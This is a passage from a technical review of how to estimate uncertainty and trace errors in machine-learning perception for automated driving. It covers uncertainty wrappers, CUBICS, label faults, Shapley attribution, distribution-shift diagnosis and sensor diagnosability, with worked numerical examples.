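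The practical argument for estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately is that they call for different actions. The CREDENCE study sorts predictions into four groups, according to whether each estimate is high or low. When only epistemic uncertainty is high, it recommends collecting more training data, and the model was right on 57 per cent of these reviews. When only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it recommends asking a person, although the model was right on 86 per cent of these reviews, more often than when both estimates were low. Many of these reviews may have been unclear about some detail that hardly affected the overall rating.

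Evidence is mixed on whether epistemic uncertainty helps in choosing which examples to label. Gruber and colleagues cited experiments that favoured labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty. On two tabular datasets in *probly*, a software package and benchmark (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), most methods failed to beat an ordinary model trained on randomly chosen examples. Ensembles did better on CIFAR-10, but mainly because an ensemble predicts more accurately whichever examples it is trained on. On both kinds of data, choosing by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty. For a team that only needs to choose which street scenes to label next, separating out epistemic uncertainty may not be worth the effort.

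### Labels taken as given

None of these figures measures specification uncertainty. Suppose two firms run the same trained model on the same image of a person pushing a bicycle. One firm has decided that such people are pedestrians and the other is still debating it, so their specification uncertainty differs. Both still get the same aleatoric and epistemic figures, because these depend only on the model and the image.

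The tests have the same limit. In Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark, the function that generates the answers is correct by definition. If every distance label were measured to the wrong point, the plausible truths and the trained model would shift together, and all three terms of posterior risk could stay the same. An epistemic output trained on prediction error would learn to report higher uncertainty for some correct answers. For example, if the labels class people pushing bicycles as cyclists, each correct answer of "pedestrian" counts as an error.

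Hofman and colleagues explicitly treat annotation as "simply part of the data-generating process" and leave aside the annotators' own uncertainty. Some methods give a range of probabilities for each class. Under this assumption, a developer can test whether the actual vote shares fall within that range by using datasets such as CIFAR-10H, which have many votes per image. Datasets with a single label per image do not allow this test.

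Annotators' votes therefore reveal some specification uncertainty, because a model can learn that people split over pushed bicycles even in bright, sharp images. However, each image needs many votes. If 70 per cent of all annotators would answer "pedestrian", the true entropy is 0.88 bits, but three annotators will all agree on 37 per cent of such images, which then get a target of zero. A model trained on the entropy of three votes would learn an average of 0.58 bits, and one trained on five votes 0.71. Correcting this would require more votes per image rather than more images.

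Even an accurate estimate of the split does not identify its cause. An aleatoric output trained on votes combines the effects of vague definitions, slips and dark images, because the votes do. CREDENCE's advice to ask a person would only add another vote where the firm needs a clearer rule. None of these experiments varied the instructions, but a developer could randomise them, as described earlier, and train one aleatoric output on labels made under the old rule and another on labels made under the new one. A large difference between the two outputs on a bright image would suggest that the definition contributes to the uncertainty.

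## Estimating error by operating situation

An ensemble calculates its uncertainty figures from its own outputs. Developers can also estimate a model's uncertainty by measuring how often it was wrong in certain conditions, such as rain after dark, and applying that error rate whenever the conditions return. They don't need to know how the model works, so the method also suits a model bought from a supplier. The resulting figure is easy to interpret as the probability that an output is wrong, but someone still has to decide which outputs count as wrong.

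### Model fit, input quality and scope

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a scheme, proposed by Kläs and Vollmer, that sorts the causes of wrong outputs into three layers. Model fit covers the errors a model makes even on good inputs of the kind it was built for. Input quality covers the additional errors on poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is being used in the conditions it was intended for. For example, a model tested on German traffic signs is out of scope on roads in the United States.

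Developers can measure the first two layers, model fit and input quality, by subtraction. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear images and 7 per cent in rain. The scheme attributes 2 percentage points to model fit and the other 5 to input quality. But if the training set contained hardly any rain, adding rainy scenes might reduce the 7 per cent to 4, so some of the apparent run-time error came from the development data. The layers therefore only partly match the three stages.

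| Layer | Closest stage | What else can affect the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | Development data | The type and size of the model; faulty test labels |
| Input quality | Run time | Too few training examples of poor inputs |
| Scope compliance | Run time, compared with the intended scope | A scope that was badly specified or badly sampled |

The scheme has no separate layer for unclear concepts. It defines uncertainty as the likelihood of a wrong output, which assumes that people have already decided which output is right. If half the test labels call people pushing bicycles pedestrians and the other half call them cyclists, the model will be marked wrong on many of them whatever it answers, and the developer will record this as poor model fit.

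Kläs allows for concepts that change. He notes that Germany introduced, altered or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, and treats such changes as a loss of scope compliance. A developer can detect this loss by checking the date against the traffic regulations, but has no such check for a definition that was vague from the start.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) turned the scheme into software that wraps around a model and attaches an uncertainty estimate to each output without changing the model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to build such a wrapper for pedestrian detection.

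The developer first chooses quality factors, which are conditions likely to affect the model, such as rain, distance or a dirty lens. The vehicle must be able to measure them, for example with a rain sensor or a separate network that recognises rain. The developer then runs the model on labelled images and records the quality factors for each image and whether the output was right. From these records, an algorithm builds a decision tree, a sequence of questions such as "Is it raining?" and "Is the person more than 15 metres away?". The algorithm selects questions that separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones, so each path through the tree ends in a group of cases with a similar chance of error.

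Next, the developer sends fresh labelled images through the finished tree and counts the errors in each group. These images must represent the intended use, because a group's error rate would otherwise reflect the wrong mix of conditions. The wrapper uses an upper confidence limit on each group's error rate rather than the observed rate, since a small group can have few errors by luck.

Suppose one group contains people more than 15 metres away in the rain, and the model was wrong on 2 of the 200 fresh images in it. The observed error rate is 1 per cent. For a confidence level of 99.9 per cent, the developer looks for the error rate p at which two or fewer errors in 200 would have a probability of only 0.001:

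(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ = 0.001

The solution is about 5.5 per cent, and the wrapper reports this figure for every later image in the group. With 20 errors in 2,000 images, the observed rate would be the same, but the limit would fall to 1.9 per cent.

Finally, the wrapper allows for the chance that the vehicle is out of scope. If that chance is 2 per cent and the developer cautiously counts every out-of-scope output as wrong, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.945 × 0.98, or about 7.4 per cent.

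Because the figure is a limit, a high value can simply mean that there is little evidence. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* that an uncertainty of 100 per cent means that nothing is known about whether the output is wrong, whereas a failure probability of 100 per cent means that it is certainly wrong. They describe software that replaces an estimate with a worst-case value when the estimate's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This threshold can depend on the situation. For example, it can be higher for a car moving at walking pace than for one on a motorway.

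The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which video frames rarely are. If the model made no errors on 200 independent images, the limit at 99.9 per cent confidence would be 3.4 per cent. But if the images were ten frames from each of 20 approaches to a crossing, and the model always got all ten frames of an approach right or all ten wrong, the developer would have only 20 independent cases and the limit would be 29 per cent.

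### Traffic signs and simulated pedestrians

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested wrappers on 1,307 image series from cars approaching German traffic signs. The images had no weather records, so the researchers added nine kinds of artificial disturbance, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather data. Each group in the decision tree had at least 200 cases, and the confidence level was 99.9 per cent.

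The model misclassified 7.89 per cent of single images. A majority vote over all images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average, and 3.69 per cent by the tenth image. Groß and colleagues then compared ways of estimating the vote's uncertainty. Their new wrapper added factors such as how many earlier outputs agreed with the current vote and how certain those outputs had been.

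They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the error rate.

| Output and uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
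| Vote, ordinary wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of all uncertainties so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, new wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties was by far the most overconfident method. Three images with an uncertainty of 5 per cent each would give a product of 0.0125 per cent, but a dirty lens can cause the same mistake in all three. The new wrapper could guarantee an uncertainty of 0.72 per cent for 65.9 per cent of cases. At this confidence level, a limit that low requires at least 956 error-free images in the group. Because the images came in series of ten, the number of independent cases was probably much smaller than the number of images.

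The weather and lens factors improved the error estimates surprisingly little. A wrapper that always output the overall error rate would have scored 0.0726 on single images and 0.0526 on the vote. The ordinary wrapper, which used only the conditions of the current image, improved on these scores by 9 and 5 per cent respectively. The new wrapper improved on the vote score by 32 per cent, mostly because it also used the model's earlier outputs. The vote is less reliable when those outputs disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show whether rain or poor training caused it.

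Conditions mattered more in Gerber and colleagues' pedestrian study. They ran the YOLOv3 detector on images from the CARLA driving simulator of people crossing the road up to 25 metres from the car. The wrapper's factors included weather, distance and how much of the person was hidden. The study used about 400,000 cases to set the limits, about 400,000 more for the final test, and a confidence level of 99.99 per cent. The decision tree scored 0.122, whereas always stating the overall error rate would have scored 0.203.

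The study mainly aimed to remove sudden jumps in the uncertainty estimates, because a tree that splits at 15 metres can give very different values at 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Averaging many trees smoothed the jumps and slightly improved the Brier score, to 0.119. But overconfidence rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.059, so the smoother estimates are less suitable for safety decisions.

Gerber and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true box by at least 25 per cent. If the true box covers only the person, a detector's box that also includes a pushed bicycle would pass this test, though it failed the 50 per cent threshold in the earlier example. At the 50 per cent threshold, the wrapper would give a higher uncertainty for people pushing bicycles, even though the model, the weather and the street were the same.

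Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared wrappers with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers intended to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They found that the wrapper's estimates for single answers were the most reliable, though conformal prediction was not designed for that task. Combining the two methods gave the best sets of answers.

### Estimating whether the system is in scope

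Groß and colleagues left the scope part out of their study because all their images were within the intended scope. A developer can cover some of it with simple limits, such as a map of permitted roads. For the rest, Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* proposes comparing recent images with the training data.

The method measures the statistical distance between a batch of images and the training set, using the features that the model calculates just before its answer. To convert this distance into an uncertainty, Fraunhofer IESE damaged traffic-sign images with effects such as blur and fog, then fitted a curve relating distance to the model's error rate, using 1,500 batches of 50 images. In ten sample batches of ordinary traffic signs, the estimated uncertainty was between 0 and 0.11. For photographs of house numbers, which the model had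 never seen, it was between 0.88 and 1.

Person detection was harder. Batches from COCO, the everyday photographs on which the detector was trained, scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and street scenes from Cityscapes scored between 0.43 and 0.47. A score of 0.45 is hard to interpret because Cityscapes contains plenty of ordinary pedestrians, and Fraunhofer IESE does not report how often the detector was wrong about them. The curve also came from blurred and foggy images, which would be an input-quality problem under the three-layer scheme. A wrapper that added this estimate to its own figure for fog could count the effect of fog twice.

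### CUBICS

Recent studies still judge a model by its operating conditions but use different calculations. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) take critical conditions from a hazard analysis and combine them with data and model uncertainties in a Bayesian network. They demonstrate the method on object detection for automated parking. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a monitor based on fuzzy logic and penalizes the monitor for unnecessary interventions because they make the perception system less available.

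*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates reliability from records collected during operation. In shadow mode, for example, a model runs in the vehicle without controlling it, so engineers can record its mistakes safely. They divide the operational design domain into situations by combining conditions, so two kinds of rain, two of wind and two times of day give eight situations. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

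For each situation, it counts successes r and failures s. It then uses subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that gives lack of evidence its own value. With a neutral starting assumption,

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no records, the expected success rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. After 5 successes and 17 failures, the expected success rate falls to 0.25 and the uncertainty to 0.083.

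The vehicle's operating situation may be uncertain. If the vehicle assigns a probability of 0.8 to clear weather and 0.2 to fog, and the model misses a pedestrian, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record. This ignores the evidence the miss provides about the weather. Suppose the model misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog. By Bayes' rule, the miss raises the probability of fog from 0.2 to 0.56. If the vehicle always assigned these same probabilities to the weather, the method's estimates for both situations would approach the overall failure rate of 18 per cent.

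CUBICS calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation by how often it is expected to occur, so a firm can adapt the estimate to a new place. If a detector finds 65 per cent of people on clear days and 25 per cent in fog at dawn, and a town has nine clear-day encounters for every one in dawn fog, the expected detection rate there is 61 per cent.

Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 operating cycles across eight situations with known failure rates. The estimated rates approached the true ones, but the estimates for rare situations stayed less certain. The simulation always identified the situation correctly, so the test confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

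They then trained the YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images with labels for weather and time of day, and applied the method to its 10,000 validation images. These images, which people had already labelled, stood in for field records. For the person class, each labelled person counted as a success if the detector found them and a failure if it didn't.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
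|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues use fog as an example of a situation where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. But if the 22 people were independent cases, the chance that the true rate exceeds one half would be only about 0.5 per cent. More testing would still be sensible, because several of those people may have been in the same image.

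The weighted overall rate was also 0.653, as expected when the frequencies of the situations come from the same records as the successes and failures. Its uncertainty was about 21 times the pooled value, because it includes doubt about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. Estimating by situation therefore adds separate rates and a wider uncertainty, but it would change the overall rate only if the firm had different frequencies for the place where it will operate.

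The starting assumption matters only where there are few records. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the rate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but left the rate for clear days at 0.650. In another case, the validation set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gave an expected success rate of one third with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a simple count would have given a rate of zero.

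Herd and colleagues also moved some of the clear-day records into other situations to simulate a vehicle misjudging the weather. They conclude that such mistakes blur the differences between situations without producing false precision. According to the formulas, however, misplaced records can make the estimate for a rare situation much too optimistic and also make it look better supported. Moving 1 per cent of the clear-day records into the foggy group would raise that group's expected success rate from 0.25 to 0.51 and lower its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

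Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Ten conditions with two values each would produce 1,024 situations, many with almost no records. Old records count as much as new ones, so the estimate responds slowly if the model's performance changes. Missing a nearby pedestrian in full view counts the same as missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. A wrapper's decision tree avoids creating so many sparse situations by splitting only where the error rates differ and by merging groups that are too small. But with a minimum of 200 cases per group, it would have merged the 22 people in the fog into a larger one.

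### Faults in the reference standard

Wrappers and CUBICS both need someone to decide whether each output was a success, and those decisions can be wrong. Suppose a detector classifies figures as pedestrians or non-pedestrians and is wrong 4 per cent of the time, while the labels are wrong 3 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the detector disagrees with the labels in 6.8 per cent of cases. If it has learned to repeat every labelling mistake, it disagrees in only 1 per cent. Collecting more records brings the confidence limit closer to the disagreement rate, not to the detector's true error rate of 4 per cent.

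A blood-cell study shows the first kind of distortion. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for models that identify cell types, using experts' manual sorting as the reference standard. They examined three blood samples for which the predicted share of one cell type was doubtful. In the first, they judged the model right and the manual sorting less accurate, but the wrapper still reported high uncertainty because experts commonly sort such cells differently. In the second, two cell types overlapped in the measurements, so the remedy was a new blood sample or different markers. In the third, the model was wrong. The researchers had to inspect plots of the cells to tell these cases apart.

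In the third sample, the wrapper's range for the cell type was too narrow to include the reference value. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that this may be because the 2.3 million cells used to set the limits came from only 33 blood samples and so were not independent cases.

One response is to add uncertainty by judgement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) does this for a traffic cone detector that had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. It increases the uncertainty of the result because the quality of the dataset was not fully known. In operation, the method raises confidence in the safety claim while the detector stays within a set limit for missed cones, and lowers confidence immediately when the detector exceeds that limit. The added uncertainty makes the claim more cautious, but it doesn't correct a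 success rate that is too high or too low because of faulty labels.

Outside a simulator, a vehicle in shadow mode has no labels for the data it has just recorded, so a developer might use a laser scanner as the reference. Suppose 100 pedestrians pass in fog. The laser detects 90 of them, and the camera detects 81 of those 90 and none of the other 10. Measured against the laser, the camera's success rate is 90 per cent, but its true rate is 81 per cent, because the comparison leaves out the 10 people both sensors missed.

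The simplest field check for these faults is to have people who can't see the model's answer relabel a random sample of cases from each situation. The sample has to include apparent successes. In the example where the detector repeats every labelling mistake, about 3 per cent of its apparent successes are errors, so a sample of 300 apparent successes should contain about nine. Checking only the recorded failures would find none of them. In the example with independent errors, relabelling the recorded failures would reveal that the label was wrong and the detector right in 43 per cent of them.

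The people relabelling the data also need better information than the original annotators had. A pedestrian who appears as a dark smudge at 40 metres is often easy to recognise a few seconds later, so they can use later frames to judge earlier ones. They should also search those frames for people the system never detected. To find cases that every sensor on the vehicle missed, the firm needs a reference from outside the vehicle, such as a roadside camera or a test track where staff place a known number of dummies in the fog.

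Even a perfect view of the scene doesn't settle whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The firm can count the same records once under each rule. If the error rate in a situation is 5 per cent under one rule and 12 per cent under the other, the difference comes from the specification, and the firm has to choose a rule before it can use either figure as the run-time uncertainty.

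## Methods for tracing an error to a stage

Once a firm has chosen a rule for counting errors, it can look for their causes with a counterfactual test, in which it repairs one stage, leaves the others unchanged and checks which errors disappear. For example, a detector might mistake a person pushing a bicycle for a cyclist. If it gets the same image right after the firm corrects some training labels and changes nothing else, the faulty labels were a cause of the error.

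### What a repair changes

The specification and the data are hard to repair separately, because a definition reaches the model only through labelled examples. A workable convention is to assign each label change to one of the two repairs. To repair the specification, the firm decides whether people pushing bicycles are pedestrians and applies the decision to existing labels that the old instructions left open. To repair the data, it corrects labelling mistakes and adds missing scenes, labelling them under the old instructions. A run-time repair keeps the trained model unchanged and gives it a better reading of the same scene, for instance from a camera that works better in low light.

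Developers can also correct an output by hand, but this only helps with intermediate outputs. Replacing the final output with the right answer removes every error, whichever stage caused it, so it does not show where the error arose.

The firm has to settle the reference standard before it starts. Suppose a test set contains 100 people pushing bicycles, and the model calls 40 of them pedestrians and 60 cyclists. If the test labels call them all cyclists, the model makes 40 errors. If the firm then decides that they are pedestrians and changes the test labels, the same model makes 60 errors, and settling the definition appears to have made it less accurate. To avoid this, the firm should relabel the test set under the new definition, then score every version of the system against it, including the unrepaired one.

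Chance also affects the comparison, since two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights make somewhat different errors. If the error rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between one run of each version has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so an improvement of 1 point could easily be due to chance. With ten runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference in average error rates falls to about 0.2 points.

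### Dividing an error rate among three repairs

In an invented example, a detector is wrong in 12 per cent of test cases. Repairing the specification alone removes 1 percentage point, repairing the data alone removes 4, and the run-time repair alone removes 3. Combining the specification and data repairs removes 8 points, specification and run time removes 4, and data and run time removes 7. All three together remove 11, leaving 1 point that none of these repairs can remove.

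Repairing both the specification and the data removes 3 points more than the sum of what each repair removes alone. This could happen if the old dataset contained few pushed bicycles, so that a new rule changed few labels, while new scenes labelled under the old instructions taught the model inconsistent answers. The credit for each repair then depends on the order of the repairs, as in the earlier example with the labelling rule and the camera.

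| Order of repair | Specification | Data | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, data, run time | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Specification, run time, data | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Data, specification, run time | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Data, run time, specification | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Run time, specification, data | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Run time, data, specification | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. They add up to the full 11 points, and here they split the 3 shared points equally between specification and data.

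The equal split follows from giving every order the same weight, even though the firm will carry out only one of them. The result also depends on how many repairs the firm distinguishes. Suppose it counts correcting labels and adding scenes as separate repairs, and the 3 shared points disappear only when it does both and settles the definition. Each of the three repairs then gets 1 of those points. The specification's share falls from 2.5 to 2, and the combined share of labels and scenes rises from 5.5 to 6, although the detector has not changed.

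The individual results are more useful than the average for choosing what to do next. A firm that can make only one repair should repair the data, which removes 4 points. If it has already settled the definition, repairing the data removes 7 points.

Shapley values don't establish who is to blame, because a share of 2.5 points doesn't show who had a duty to make the repair or what a court would accept as a cause.

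### Explaining a drop in performance

When a model does worse in use than in testing, a firm can estimate the effect of some changes in the data without retraining, by reweighting the old test data. If dusk scenes made up 10 per cent of the old data and make up 40 per cent of the new, each old dusk scene gets a weight of four and every other scene a weight of two thirds. The reweighted error rate estimates what the model's error rate would be if only the share of dusk scenes had changed.

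*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) combines this reweighting with Shapley values. The method estimates the model's performance with every combination of old and new parts of the process that generates the data, then divides the change in performance among those parts. In one test, a model trained on intensive-care patients in the American Midwest predicted deaths in Southern hospitals. Its Brier score worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 per cent, to a change in patients' ages. The researchers had created part of that change by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. When they added more older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6 per cent. This supports the diagnosis, but it also shows that the share of the loss attributed to a cause does not predict how much a repair will achieve.

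The method requires developers to know which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same rise in error could come from a change in the inputs or in the outcomes, depending on the direction of cause, which the data alone can't establish. For tissue images from five hospitals, they assumed that images determine labels, because pathologists label what they see. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images rather than in how images relate to labels.

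Reweighting fails if the old data contain no dusk scenes at all. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the old and new data only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. With P for the old data, Q for the new data, S for a mixture of the shared inputs and R for the error rate on a given kind of input,

increase in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

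The three terms are the effects of an increase in hard but familiar inputs, a changed relation between inputs and labels, and inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose the share of dusk scenes rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and a new labelling contractor reads the rules differently, which raises the error rate from 4 to 6 per cent in bright scenes and from 20 to 22 per cent at dusk. The overall error rate then rises from 5.6 to 14 per cent. The three terms are 1.7, 2.0 and 4.7 points with the mixture that Cai and colleagues recommend, and 1.1, 2.0 and 5.3 points with another they consider. They acknowledge that the boundary between familiar and rare inputs is somewhat arbitrary, though their conclusions changed little with the choice of mixture.

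The researchers tested the method by fixing the problems it identified. A model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted employment correctly for 61 per cent of people in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss in accuracy to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The researchers had deliberately left out education, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed its errors to unfamiliar inputs. Adding people of all ages to the training data raised its accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When young people were merely overrepresented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

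However, the categories do not correspond to the three stages. In Maryland, the relation between features and labels appeared to change because an input was missing. A new labelling rule would increase the same term, and so could a camera fault that removed a useful detail. The result also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues tested a satellite-image classifier that had learned features meant to look alike in old and new images. It lost less accuracy than an ordinary classifier to changes in the features but more to changes in their relation to the labels, and it did no better overall.

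*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. The method reproduces both on older data with known labels, then undoes one fault while leaving everything else in its current state. The test used simulated faults and a model that predicted which subscribers would leave a music-streaming service. In week 9, correcting the monetary units offered by far the largest gain, but an evaluation that ignored changes in the subscribers showed this repair as slightly harmful. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity records would have lowered the model's F1 score.

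A firm that tests repairs on last year's roads may choose the wrong one for this year's. The method doesn't cover changes in how a label is defined, which Leest and colleagues leave to future work. They tested it only on tabular data.

### Correcting one component at a time

In a system with several components, people can correct one component's output and let the rest run as usual. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* for a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it finds, a language model turns them into 500 candidate sentences without access to the picture, and a reranker chooses one. Paid online workers corrected each component's output on 1,000 images, and workers also rated the resulting captions.

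| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the visual detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The gains from correcting components separately add up to 27.5 points, and the joint gain is 29.1. The comparison doesn't include corrections to pairs of components, which a Shapley calculation would need.

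Some corrections made captions worse. When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1 per cent. In one case, the picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and workers removed the word "computer", which the detector had listed by mistake. The language model then gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, and the new caption described a person instead. A developer who judged the detector by the final caption would have concluded that its mistake was harmless or even useful.

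In another case, a caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had given the word a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence. Nushi and colleagues conclude that the components' contributions to this error can't be separated.

This kind of test shows which component made an error, but not which stage the error came from. The detector might have wrongly listed a blender because the picture was dark or because someone had mislabelled similar pictures in the training data. The human corrections show roughly what a near-perfect component would achieve, and a real repair would probably achieve less. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850.

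*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a faulty module in driving software. Language models read a recording of a failed drive, propose which module was at fault and check each proposal against the recorded messages. The method identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In its few mistakes, it mostly chose a module next to the faulty one. The bugs were all in prediction, planning or control, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would locate perception faults.

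### Tracing a prediction to training examples

To find out whether a training image caused an error, a developer can remove it, retrain the model and look at the same prediction again. Doing this for each of a million images would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. For a model trained on n examples,

change in loss after removing example z ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

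Here g_test and g_z measure how the losses on the test image and the training example respond to small changes in the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative result means that removing the training example would lower the loss on the test image.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains that attribution scores can mark a training image as opposing the right answer when the model represents it similarly to the test image but its label is different. For a misclassified pushed bicycle, the opposing images might include dozens of pushed bicycles labelled "cyclist". The paper also extends the method to find influential parts of images, and tests this extension by masking those parts and retraining.

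Retraining remains necessary because estimates of each training example's influence are rough. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRAK, a widely used approximation, can have large errors but still separates highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. A developer can therefore use TRAK to shortlist examples, then correct their labels and retrain.

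Scoring training images one at a time can miss a fault that many of them share. If 200 similar images carry the same wrong label, removing one may change nothing, even though correcting all 200 would remove the error. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score sets of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without them. This method favours varied sets over near-duplicates. However, it finds the examples that made the model sure of its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

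These scores can only be used to identify images that are already in the training set. If the set has no images of bicycles being pushed at dusk, the method will still return the most influential of the existing images, and the developer has to notice what is missing. A list of wrong labels also does not show whether the annotators made mistakes or followed a bad rule.

Computation is a further limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)* retrieves training passages that resemble an output because estimating the effect of removing passages was intractable at that scale. Resemblance is weaker evidence, since a similar passage may not have affected the model.

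### Which faults the tests can distinguish

During operation, a vehicle can compare its sensors' outputs. Suppose the radar and the laser scanner agree, but the camera disagrees with both. If at most one sensor is wrong, it must be the camera. But if two can be wrong, the radar and the laser scanner may have made the same mistake, and the comparisons would give the same results.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a measure of this limit from research on computers with many processors. A system is κ-diagnosable if its test results are always enough to identify the active faults when there are no more than κ. Equivalently, no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same results. The three sensors above are 1-diagnosable.

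Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied the measure to Apollo in a driving simulator. They used 18 tests that compared the obstacles reported by the camera, laser, radar and the module that combines them. The number of faults they could guarantee to identify depended on how far they trusted the tests:

| Assumption about the tests | Faults identifiable with certainty |
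|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it checks is faulty | 5 |
| A test may pass if everything it checks is faulty | 3 |
| A test may pass whatever is faulty | 0 |

Even without a guarantee, the system can make a good guess about which faults are present. The best method on the ordinary tests correctly judged 93.3 per cent of possible faults as present or absent. It was correct for 96.7 per cent of faults in the modules' outputs and 83.0 per cent of faults in the modules themselves, which the tests check only indirectly. In a simulation with a deer on the road, the alarm came on when the radar detected the deer and the camera didn't. The alarm turned off when the deer left the radar's view, because the camera and the laser both missed the deer and so their outputs agreed.

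A vehicle can sometimes gather better evidence about a fault by moving. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) simulates a spacecraft near an asteroid whose camera might be damaged, moving too fast relative to the scene, or seeing too little detail. The software predicts the results of six image checks under each fault, compares these predictions with the actual results, and turns the craft towards the views that would best distinguish the faults. Every method tested identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the one that chose its own views identified all the mild ones. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time, so it would not cover a missing rule combined with a dark image.

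The same limit applies when tracing an error to one of the three stages. We cannot tell by comparing sensors whether the labelling rule was bad or annotators ignored a good one, because every sensor's model may have been trained on the same labels.

### When one error has several causes

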